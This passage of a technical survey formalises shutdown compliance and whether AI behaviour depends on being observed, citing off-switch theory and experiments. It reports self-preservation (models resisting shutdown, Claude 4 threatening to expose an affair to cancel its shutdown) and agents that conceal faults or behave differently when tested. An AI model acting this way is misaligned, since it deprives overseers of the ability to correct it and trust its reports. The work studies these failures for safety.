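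If 20% of machines had faults, the concealer's expected utility would be −1. A vigilant overseer would then press the off-switch without any report. People in this world don't, so the concealer would fail. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. The example shows that this holds only where the overseer's remaining information already justifies pressing the off-switch.

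Carey and Everitt accept that the definition allows other manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the net effect is positive. The definition also concerns behaviour, whereas Soares and colleagues ask that an agent not attempt to manipulate. Carey and Everitt see this as an advantage, since testing behaviour requires no access to the agent's internals. However, an evaluator does need to specify a particular human, because the same agent may be controllable by one person and not by another, and to know that human's utility function.

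### The off-switch game

Another approach gives an agent a reason to leave the switch alone. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The human knows whether the action would be good for them, but the agent is unsure.

With the numbers above, acting at once is worth 0.5 and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human allows the action when it is worth 1 and stops it when it is worth −9, so waiting is worth 0.95. Waiting is best because the human's decision contains information that the agent lacks.

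The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.95 − 1.4e, so when e is above about 32%, waiting is worth less than acting at once. The agent's own errors are more serious. An agent that is wrongly certain its action is good expects to gain nothing from waiting, so any chance of a human mistake is enough to make it act.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the more general scheme in which an agent learns what a human wants by observing her. An agent with a wrong model of the human can violate each of the first four demands. The paper considers such errors realistic and points out that a shutdown button is there for when all other assurances have failed.

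### Nayebi's guarantees and their limits

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on the agent's uncertainty. He gives it five separate utilities, for waiting for the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights α₁ to α₅ ensure that task performance cannot buy a violation of the others. If B is the largest possible size of the task utility, one condition is

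α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

An agent that acts without waiting drops from +1 to −1 on the first utility, losing 2α₁. It could gain at most 2α₃ for truthfulness, α₄ for reversibility and 2Bα₅ for the task. The condition makes the loss larger than these gains combined.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything, an optimal agent of this kind waits, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages. If developers learn the utilities only approximately, the probability of a violation in one round is at most proportional to the total error.

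For games with several rounds, he requires that the agent never disable, hide or press the switch. He also adds a measure of lost human control, and no move may raise its expected value above what it would be if the agent did nothing. This is a baseline reading with inaction as the baseline. It bans only increases in lost control, so a truthful report that leads the human to press the switch need not violate it. But an agent that says nothing about a fault does no worse than inaction, and it gets the maximum truthfulness utility because only false messages are penalised. An agent could therefore wait for approval, as in the theorem, and receive it from a human who has not been told about the fault.

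Nayebi also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions. Given any program, we can build an agent that runs the program, violates the conditions if the program halts, and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could decide whether this agent ever violates the conditions would solve the halting problem. This holds even if the algorithm has access to one of the protocols proposed for supervising advanced AI, such as debate between two models.

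The proof requires agents with unlimited memory. For a finite Kripke structure, an algorithm can still check all the readings above. For agents in general, Nayebi proposes checking a fixed number of steps, and claims that a randomised algorithm can do this in polynomial time while keeping the model's weights private. He defines safety over those steps as a violation probability of exactly zero, which sampling alone cannot establish. An agent might misbehave only when given a secret 100-bit password, which no realistic number of random trials would find. Sampling can put an upper bound on the violation probability. For example, 3,000 independent runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that it is below about 0.1%.

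### Why preferences lead to influence

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains why agents tend to violate the requirement even if nobody intended them to. The agent in its example can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 10% and 90% respectively, and the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, trying to prevent a press 9.4, and trying to cause one 4.6. If we swap the two values, trying to cause a press becomes the best option.

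His First Theorem generalises this to agents that need not have a utility function. If an agent prefers staying on to shutdown, or the reverse, it reliably chooses to manipulate the button to get the outcome it prefers. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of the outcomes it prefers, and does not mind manipulating the button as such. If the baseline is "leave the button alone", every such agent influences whether the button is pressed.

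An agent could avoid this by being indifferent to the press, but the Second Theorem shows how rare that would be. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life. For lives of equal length, it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to that short life, and that short life to a long one with one fact. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two options.

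A loss from manipulating the off-switch won't necessarily stop the agent either. If the agent would accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, and prefers staying on to shutting down, it will also accept that loss to stay on. The Third Theorem shows that more patient agents will accept larger losses to do this.

Soares and colleagues tried to create indifference artificially. After a press, their agent receives the utility of shutting down plus a correction, chosen so that its expected total is the same as if nobody had pressed. The agent then has no incentive to change the probability of a press alone, but it also has no incentive to make its subagents obey shutdown commands. It can even gain by causing a press after a bad outcome. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after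 tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction brings its total after a press up to 10 as well, so the agent expects more from building the arm than from watching.

We should ask what would happen if we set the button to "unpressed", instead of conditioning on there being no press. The coin would still land tails half the time, so both actions would be worth 5 and the arm would gain nothing. Carey and Everitt describe a proposal of this kind, called causal indifference, which also gives the agent a reason to build obedient subagents but no reason to keep the human properly informed, so it does not rule out the concealer's behaviour.

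Thornley himself suggests training agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths. As Thorstad recounts, Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that extends the game. They rewarded the agent for collecting many coins in a game of a given length and for neutrality, which means making all lengths equally likely. With two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent steps on the button in half of its games. It still influences when it shuts down, but it has no reason to give anything up for a longer game.

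Others have proposed agents that want to shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends this idea and argues that the resulting incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is not so serious. Such an agent would still violate demand 3.

Thorstad objects to using Thornley's First Theorem in arguments about catastrophe. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so an agent that receives one may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also be reluctant to defy them. These reasons can lead an agent to comply with a request, but the concealer acts before anybody knows enough to make one.

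### Shutdown experiments on language models

The experiments so far mostly test obedience. In Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues' study, described at the start, asking for the next maths problem triggered a shutdown. Thorstad also reports that telling models to comply with shutdown requests lowered resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, and that Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction said shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at DeepMind then told three models how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for problems, and the resistance disappeared. These comparisons between groups of runs show how instructions affect obedience.

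Another experiment, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, did give a model a chance to prevent a shutdown. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This behavior is easy to detect because the threat is visible in a single run, whereas an agent that simply left out bad news would produce no such evidence.

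In the newest of these experiments, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to shut down, and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six versions of the request at ten positions, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator.

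Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). In 60.8% of the SWE-chat failures, the model had confirmed the signature before failing to comply, and models often gave finishing their work as the reason.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a version without signatures, and one in which they planted a shutdown request in files or query results that the agent read during its task. The right response to a planted request was to continue the task. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

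| Model | Did not comply, with signatures | Did not comply, without signatures | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

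Some of the disobedience to unsigned requests may therefore be reasonable caution. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the genuine requests that it could not verify, but also ignored all but one of the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the planted ones.

The design closely matches Carey and Everitt's obedience condition because the experimenters set the shutdown request themselves, regardless of what the agent did earlier. For the same reason, it cannot measure the agent's influence on the request. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They suggest future tests in which the agent can affect whether and when a request is sent.

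To apply the baseline reading, such a test would also need a second set of runs with the same tasks and overseer, but with the default behaviour replacing the agent's. The evaluators could then compare how often the overseer asks for a shutdown in each set. They would have to choose the default first, and if they chose silence, an agent that hides faults would look harmless.

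## Specifying that behaviour does not depend on being observed

The observation requirement is a form of noninterference. The high input is a flag for whether anyone is observing the agent, and the low output is the agent's actions. In the fault example, the flag w was separate from the fault f, so it was easy to tell which runs to compare, and the repaired HyperLTL formula required equal actions for as long as the faults were equal. A language model has no such flag. It receives one text, which sets the task and also contains any cues about observation.

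### One text for the task and the cues

If we treat the whole prompt as the low input, a model that always picks its most probable next token meets the requirement automatically, because the same prompt always produces the same output. Such a model would pass even if it concealed faults whenever a prompt looked like real use, because those prompts differ from test prompts and the requirement only covers runs with identical prompts. If we treat no part of the prompt as low, the model has to respond to every prompt in the same way.

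A useful requirement needs a rule for when two prompts set the same task. If t(x) is the task that prompt x sets, the model must do the same thing for any x and x' with t(x) = t(x'). Everything about the prompt that t leaves out is high input.

Choosing t is hard because a model may be able to infer from the task itself that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows this with a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. Its developers first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that do this, then trained it not to discuss evaluations in its reasoning. When the prompt said only that the model belonged to this family, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench,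 which is also a test. The model recognised MMLU as a test from its exam format. An evaluator could remove this cue by leaving out the answer options, but that would also change the task, because the model would have to answer an open question.

"Observed" is also ambiguous, since it can mean logged or tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses one cue stating that responses are logged to improve the service and another stating that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation. A company may log all of its model's real conversations but test the model only sometimes, so its developers have to decide whether logging, testing or both should count as the high input.

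### What two runs must share

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, built their prompts for this kind of comparison. They wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 tasks and gave each paraphrase three openings. They described the prompt as part of an internal safety evaluation in one opening, as sent by a user in a live interaction in another, and as a standalone request in a neutral third.

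The speaker, the authority of the message and the rest of the opening stayed the same. If the evaluation cue had come from the system's operator and the deployment cue from a user, a difference in behaviour might have shown only that the model gives operators more weight. Comparing the paraphrases shows how much rewording alone changes behaviour. The neutral opening helps show whether the evaluation cue or the deployment cue caused a difference. A second language model judged the responses without seeing the openings, so the cue could not directly influence its verdicts.

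Even with identical task text, a cue can change more than whether the prompt looks like a test. For example, an opening that describes a private chat also indicates who will read the answer. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) demonstrates this effect on measurements inside a model. It compares average activations (the numbers a model computes internally) on the same tasks under an evaluation framing and a deployment framing, then correlates a statistic based on this comparison with model size. Across 36 pairs of framings, the correlation ranged widely enough to include two different published values. It reached +0.94 when the evaluation framing was a monitored oversight trial and the deployment framing was an agent partway through a live task.

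A cue may also change the right response. If the agent in the fault example learns that testers planted the fault, an accurate report should say so, because nobody needs to repair the machine. A harmful answer can hurt somebody in real use but probably not in a test. Whoever declares two such prompts the same task has decided that the model should ignore this difference.

### The same task with different cues

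A violation consists of runs of the model itself in which the task is the same but the behaviour differs. If the model always picks its most probable token, one pair of runs is enough to show a violation. If it samples tokens, evaluators need enough pairs to show that the cue changes how often the model responds in a certain way.

Burnat and Davidson collected seven responses to each of their 120 prompts from every model. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time with the evaluation opening, 55.0% with the live one and 47.5% with the neutral one. It gave harmful help in 3.6%, 7.1% and 6.4% of responses respectively. The refusal rate with the evaluation opening was statistically significantly higher than with the neutral one, but not the live one. Harmful help was also significantly less common with the evaluation opening than with the live one, and no task showed the opposite pattern.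 However, 14 of the 20 tasks showed no difference, and one task produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses.

Mistral-Small-3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B instead refused between 9 and 20 percentage points less often under evaluation than in live use. The base model for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct also refused less often under evaluation, by 10.7 points, which suggests that later training reversed the effect.

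These results depend on the judge. The main judge assessed whether the model had helped with the harmful task. When Burnat and Davidson used a second judge that looked for unsafe content in the response, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct still did better under evaluation, but most of the differences between model families were no longer significant. Each judge defines a different low output, so a model can violate the requirement under one judge and meet it under the other. Burnat and Davidson describe their study as a pilot.

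*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* tested four models in six languages, with each cue written in the language of the prompt. Openly announcing a safety evaluation, rather than giving a deployment cue, had an effect about three and a half times as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Differences like these are evidence of a violation if t(x) is the text that follows the cue. Many real tests are unannounced, though, so these results are weaker evidence about the cues that models meet in practice.

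The model trained to add the section sign violates the requirement by design. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the prompt also contained a statement about the setting. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations with users.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
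| IFEval | 2.8% | 51.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

On HarmBench, changing the statement from "not an evaluation" to "evaluation" raises the rate from 0.0% to 94.3% for the same requests. On MMLU, an evaluator who compared only "evaluation" with "deployment" would get 99.9% and 98.3% and might conclude that the model barely responds to being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* explains that a system can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time, so the word "deployment" does not override the exam format.

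The training did not carry over to every kind of task. On AgentHarm, where the model is asked to use software tools to do harmful things, the sign appeared only 6.3% of the time even when the prompt announced an evaluation. A paired test on those tasks alone would have missed most of the dependence.

### Measuring cues as information

Santos-Grueiro describes the problem as a flow of information. Let R be the regime (evaluation or deployment), Z everything the agent sees, and A its action. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about R. It is zero exactly when Z has the same distribution in both regimes. Since the regime can affect the action only through Z, I(A; R) is at most I(Z; R).

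If the two regimes are equally likely and every action has a loss between 0 and B, his bound on the difference in expected loss between them is

B × √(2 I(Z; R)).

For example, suppose a cue is right 55% of the time about whether anyone is watching. Its mutual information with the regime is about 0.005 nats, so the bound is about 0.1B. An agent that conceals a fault whenever the cue indicates that nobody is watching will conceal 55% of faults when unwatched and 45% when watched. If concealing a fault incurs a loss of B and reporting it incurs none, the difference in expected loss is 0.1B, almost exactly the bound.

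A long transcript can contain many such cues. If an agent goes by the majority of 101 independent cues, each right 55% of the time, it will be right about 84% of the time.

Santos-Grueiro's definition of expected loss lets the loss depend on the regime, but the bound doesn't hold in that case. Suppose every action has a loss of 0 in a test and B in real use. For an agent with no information about the regime, the expected losses in the two regimes then differ by B, while the bound is 0. The bound is correct if both regimes have the same loss function, as his proof assumes. The bound therefore limits how differently the agent can behave, but not how much more harm the same behaviour does in real use.

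Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that has positive mutual information with the evaluation. The signal can be a systematic property of the inputs, so the definition covers some agents that ignore observers. Suppose testers plant a fault in half of their tests, while only 5% of machines in real use have one. An agent that reports a fault exactly when there is one will report one in 50% of tests and 5% of real uses. It counts as evaluation-aware because its behaviour depends on the fault, which is correlated with being tested.

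This agent meets the observation requirement because the requirement compares only runs with the same value of f, which records whether there is a fault. The corresponding condition on information is I(A; R | f) = 0, which means that someone who already knows whether there is a fault learns nothing about the regime from the action. This is a probabilistic form of noninterference, but it tests the agent only for values of f that occur in both regimes.

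### What passing tests can establish

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* also contains a theorem that passing tests cannot identify an agent's underlying disposition. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The possible dispositions include some that respond to cues about evaluation.
- Two different dispositions lead to the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and to different behaviour elsewhere.

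Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour can distinguish the two dispositions. The third assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, and the proof adds only that equal behaviour produces equal data. The theorem does not depend on cues about evaluation, because two agents that differ only on an untested question would also satisfy the other assumptions. Whether the theorem matters for a given model depends on whether such a pair is realistic.

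An evaluator who already knows that the agent meets the observation requirement can rule out the pair. In the fault example, two watched runs, one with a fault and one without, then determine everything the agent does when unwatched, so the third assumption fails. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the evaluator needs evidence beyond the agent's inputs and outputs. One example would be a guarantee that the agent never receives the cue.

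He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails are always present in evaluation, but only half of the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes dangerous shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 evaluation episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. A test without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but the evaluator would have had to think of it.

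In another of his examples, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" after one system prompt and "comply" after another. It chose the right label every time on new tasks, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases after he reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning. It answered "refuse" to 458 of the reworded evaluation prompts and 501 of the reworded deployment prompts, out of 1,440 each, and answered "comply" only once. Most other responses contained no valid label. One pair of runs with the original wording is enough to show the violation, but an evaluator who used the new wording would find almost no dependence on the cue. The result of a paired test therefore applies only to the cues that the evaluator tried.

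Neither a failed paired test nor the hyperproperty itself shows why a model responds to a cue. Santos-Grueiro points out that overfitting to features of a test can produce the same behaviour as a strategy for passing it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening selected internal features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in the model GPT-OSS-20B increased its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A model that behaves differently in tests may therefore be trying to please the researchers.

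### Training a model to ignore the cue

Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove information about the regime from a model's internal representations. A small network, called a probe, learns to predict the regime from the activations in the model's last layer, while the model learns to do its task and make those predictions less accurate. The parameter α sets how strongly the training penalises information that the probe can use.

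He tested this on three behaviours in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, he trained the model to behave badly after a particular cue, then raised α from 0 during a short training run. The table shows the values of α at which the bad behaviour stopped.

| Behaviour and cue | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim when the user is a flat-earther | about 1.0 | about 0.375, but it returned at higher values |
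| Writes insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | never | 0.56 to 0.75, but it returned at higher values |
| Reveals a memorised secret in debug mode | about 0.83 | 0.44 to 0.63, then it returned and stopped again |

The probe's accuracy predicted the model's behaviour poorly. For the flat-earther cue in Qwen, the probe did no better than chance at α = 0.5, but the model still agreed with the false claim until α was near 1.0. The information may have remained in a form that this probe could not detect. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the method makes it harder for a model to depend on the regime.

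The experiments also do not directly test the observation requirement, because the cues are a persona, a year and a debug setting rather than signs of an evaluation. He checked each behaviour on one fixed prompt, so the results do not show whether it also stopped on other prompts.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

Many models represent the difference between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six open-weight models. At the best layer, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. The requirement covers only what the model does, so representing the difference does not violate it.

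It is harder to tell whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* checked whether three kinds of method could predict the section sign from the model's activations before it appeared: linear probes, a method that translates activations into words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. The best median score over four sets of prompts was 0.717, on the same scale. On one of the four sets, the best version of each method did about as well as guessing.

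Researchers can also test whether changing the representation changes behaviour by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before steering, but found it at a rate of 8% after subtracting the pattern for "this is an evaluation". According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, similar steering made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

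Results of this kind suggest a violation but don't establish one, because the hyperproperty compares runs of the same system and a steered model is a different system from the original. Steering may also change the behaviour directly, rather than by changing the model's awareness of being tested.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this second problem matters. They found neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote that it was being tested. Fixing 5,000 of them at their usual values nearly eliminated such statements. Fixing more of them also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. With 30,000 neurons fixed, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. Fixing the same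 number of random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

They then repeated the intervention but kept the part of the neurons' output that contributes directly to refusal, and found that 48% to 57% of the drop in refusals came from that part alone. The missing statements about tests explained only 4% to 10%. Unspoken awareness could account for at most the remaining 39% to 47%, some of which may come from other internal changes. Attributing the whole drop to the model no longer recognising the test would therefore overestimate the effect of awareness by at least a factor of about two.

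A steering experiment that finds no effect doesn't show that a model behaves the same whether or not it is observed, either. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness barely changed the rate of self-preserving choices in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. But words indicating awareness had appeared in only 0.8% of its responses, so there may have been little to suppress. Steering towards awareness raised that figure to 5.2% and reduced self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%. To show from a result like this that the model violates the requirement, evaluators would need to find two ordinary prompts that set the same task and produce the same difference without steering.

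### When dependence on observation is legitimate

Santos-Grueiro accepts that some tasks depend on deployment conditions and that a model trained to ignore those conditions may perform worse on them. For example, an assistant might reasonably warn a user against entering confidential information when other people will read the conversation.

Declassification, as described earlier, can exempt a truthful answer when a user asks about observation. Let q mean that the user is asking such a question, and let t stand for the task, including the question. The requirement becomes

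∀π∀π'. (q_π ∨ (a_π ↔ a_π')) W ¬(t_π ↔ t_π').

As long as two runs have the same tasks, the agent must act the same in both, except at steps where the user asks whether it is being observed. At those steps it should answer only "yes" or "no", because if it could write any text, it could also report a fault in one run and conceal it in the other. If the user's next message is the same after either answer, the agent must again act the same in both runs.

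The requirement could also release whether the agent's tools are real, since deleting a simulated customer database may be part of an exercise, while deleting a real one is serious. It would then compare two runs only if both used real tools or both used simulated ones. If every test used simulated tools and every real use had real ones, no watched run could be compared with an unwatched one, and even the switcher would pass. Evaluators can avoid this by running some tests with real tools, or by giving agents simulated tools in some unwatched runs.

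Developers may also want a model to be more careful in real use, where mistakes do harm. A one-sided requirement permits this. If the model refuses a request in a watched run, it must refuse it in every unwatched run, but it may refuse more requests when unwatched. For a model that always picks its most probable token, a refusal in a test would then guarantee a refusal in real use. By the main judge's verdicts in Burnat and Davidson's pilot, Llama-3.1-8B tended to be more careful in live use, as the requirement permits. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct tended to be less careful, giving harmful help about twice as often in live use as under evaluation.

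## Probabilistic and learned agents

A language model usually picks each token at random from a distribution, so one prompt can lead to many different runs. Such a model fails all-pairs formulas merely because it is random, and formulas with witness runs don't account for how likely each run is. We have to compare the probabilities of the model's runs to judge it properly.

### Equal and nearly equal distributions

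Probabilistic noninterference requires every low output to have the same probability whatever the high input is. In the fault example, this means

P(a | f, w = 1) = P(a | f, w = 0) for all values of f and a.

An agent that tosses a coin in every situation meets the requirement. The agent that secretly tosses a coin before learning whether anyone is watching meets it only if the coin is fair, but passes generalized noninterference even if the coin is heavily biased.

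Few trained models will have exactly equal probabilities, so an approximate form allows a difference of up to ε:

|P(a ∈ S | f, w = 1) − P(a ∈ S | f, w = 0)| ≤ ε for every f and every set S of outputs.

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) quantifies probabilistic noninterference as the largest difference in output probabilities between runs with the same low inputs. An evaluator can then estimate how far a system is from meeting the requirement.

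For the off-switch, the high input can be the choice of agent and the low output whether anyone presses the switch. When there is a fault, the noisy overseer presses with probability 0.901 under the reporter and 0.01 under the concealer, so the concealer fails for every ε below 0.891. An agent that conceals only 1% of faults lowers the probability of a press by about 0.009, so it passes with ε = 0.01, whether it conceals faults at random or conceals the most dangerous ones. The low input has to record how dangerous a fault is for the test to catch an agent that conceals the most dangerous faults. The test then compares dangerous faults separately, and for those the difference is 0.891.

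Counting the possible outputs would not detect any of this. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah, 2019) limits a leak by counting the different outputs that can occur with the same low input, which avoids running 1,025 copies of a program to check a ten-bit limit. But with the noisy overseer, there are always two possible outputs, a press and no press, whichever agent is at work.

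Small differences at each step also add up over a run. Suppose an agent deletes a log entry with probability 1% at each step when unwatched, but never does when watched. Each step meets the requirement with ε = 0.01, but over 100 steps the unwatched agent deletes at least one entry with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Developers who want to limit the difference over a whole run therefore have to apply ε to the run rather than to each step.

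### Leaks that develop during a run

In the fault example, w never changes after the first step. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, 2026) notes a similar limit in the version that Clarkson and Schneider describe, which compares only starting states. Gray's original definition applies at every step. Given the low inputs and outputs so far, also learning the high inputs so far must not change the probability of the next output.

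The two definitions differ for an agent that starts every run unwatched and conceals faults until someone walks in. All its runs start the same way, so comparing starting states reveals no violation. The agent violates Gray's definition because the person's arrival changes the probability that it conceals the next fault.

Carelli and Finkbeiner's logic, DTL, can express Gray's definition because it has conditional probabilities:

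P(G(P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]))) = 1.

The square brackets stand for the history of those facts up to the current step. The outer part means the equation holds at every step with probability 1.

DTL can also condition on everything the environment does in a run. It can therefore distinguish an agent that misbehaves 5% of the time in every environment from one that always misbehaves in 5% of environments and never in the others. If env stands for the environment's facts, the formula P(P(bad | env) > 0.4) > 0.01 is false for the first agent and true for the second, although both misbehave in 5% of runs overall.

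No algorithm can check every DTL formula, even on a finite Markov chain (a system in which chance alone determines the next state). But formulas that only test whether probabilities are equal to each other or to 1 can be checked in polynomial time, and these include Gray's definition. A version that requires only approximate equality, within ε, is outside this fragment. Carelli and Finkbeiner prove undecidability using a threshold test of whether any history, however long, raises a conditional probability above one half. Exact equality may therefore be easier to check than approximate equality for interactions of unlimited length.

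### When the agent's strategy is still open

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, a rule called a scheduler, or strategy, selects an action, and chance then determines the next state. Fixing the scheduler leaves a Markov chain.

Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended the logic HyperPCTL to these systems. A formula first quantifies over schedulers and then over the states in which copies of the system start. If "start" marks the four situations of the fault example, the observation requirement is

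∀σ ∀s(σ) ∀s'(σ). (start_s ∧ start_s' ∧ (f_s ↔ f_s')) → P(F a_s) = P(F a_s').

Both copies use the same scheduler σ, which here is the agent. The formula is false because the switcher is a possible scheduler. Replacing ∀σ with ∃σ makes it true because the reporter is also a possible scheduler. If we add the requirement that every fault must lead to a report, the formula means that some agent reports every fault and also ignores the watcher. HyperATL* lacks this kind of quantifier.

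No algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula on these systems. In ordinary probabilistic model checking, the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a state can always be achieved by schedulers without memory or randomness, and a finite system has finitely many of those. A HyperPCTL formula can also require an exact probability, which these schedulers may be unable to produce. Ábrahám and colleagues give the example of a state where one action leads to a target and the other stays put. A memoryless scheduler reaches the target with probability 1 if it picks the first action with positive probability, and with probability 0 if it never picks it. Reaching the target with probability 0.5 takes both randomness and memory. For example, a scheduler can toss a fair coin at the first step and, if it stays, keep staying forever.

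Checking becomes decidable if we consider only memoryless schedulers that make no random choices. With a single scheduler quantifier, the problem is NP-complete in the number of states for ∃ and coNP-complete for ∀. Twenty states with two actions each give about a million schedulers, so Ábrahám and colleagues translate the question into constraints for a solver instead of trying them all. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduces a related logic, PHL, and a method that allows schedulers a limited amount of memory, so it can miss a scheduler that works but needs more.

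These limits apply only when the agent's strategy has not been fixed. They do not restrict how random a finished agent with known probabilities can be, because its scheduler is fixed.

### Two copies of a neural network

A trained agent's strategy is often a neural network. If the network computes one output from one input, a run is an input-output pair, and some common requirements compare pairs of runs. Global robustness requires nearly equal inputs to give nearly equal outputs. Finkbeiner notes that engineers had long studied robustness, the guarantee that disturbances do not push a system far off course. One form of fairness requires two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, to get the same decision. This requirement has the same form as the observation requirement, with gender in place of the watcher.

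Self-composition also works for neural networks. A verification tool makes two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate variables, adds the condition that relates their inputs, and searches for a pair of inputs whose outputs break the requirement. If a complete search finds no such pair, the requirement holds for all inputs.

A standard approach relies on neurons that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. One such neuron is enough to represent the switcher. Let f (fault) and w (watcher) be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the agent conceal when max(0, f − w) is above 0.5. The two copies share f but have separate watcher values, w and w'. Each copy's neuron is either on, with output z, or off, with output 0. This gives four cases, and all the conditions are linear within each case. With the first neuron on and the second off, a violation requires f −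 w > 0.5 and f − w' ≤ 0. The values f = 1, w = 0 and w' = 1 satisfy both conditions and correspond to the switcher's unwatched and watched runs with a fault.

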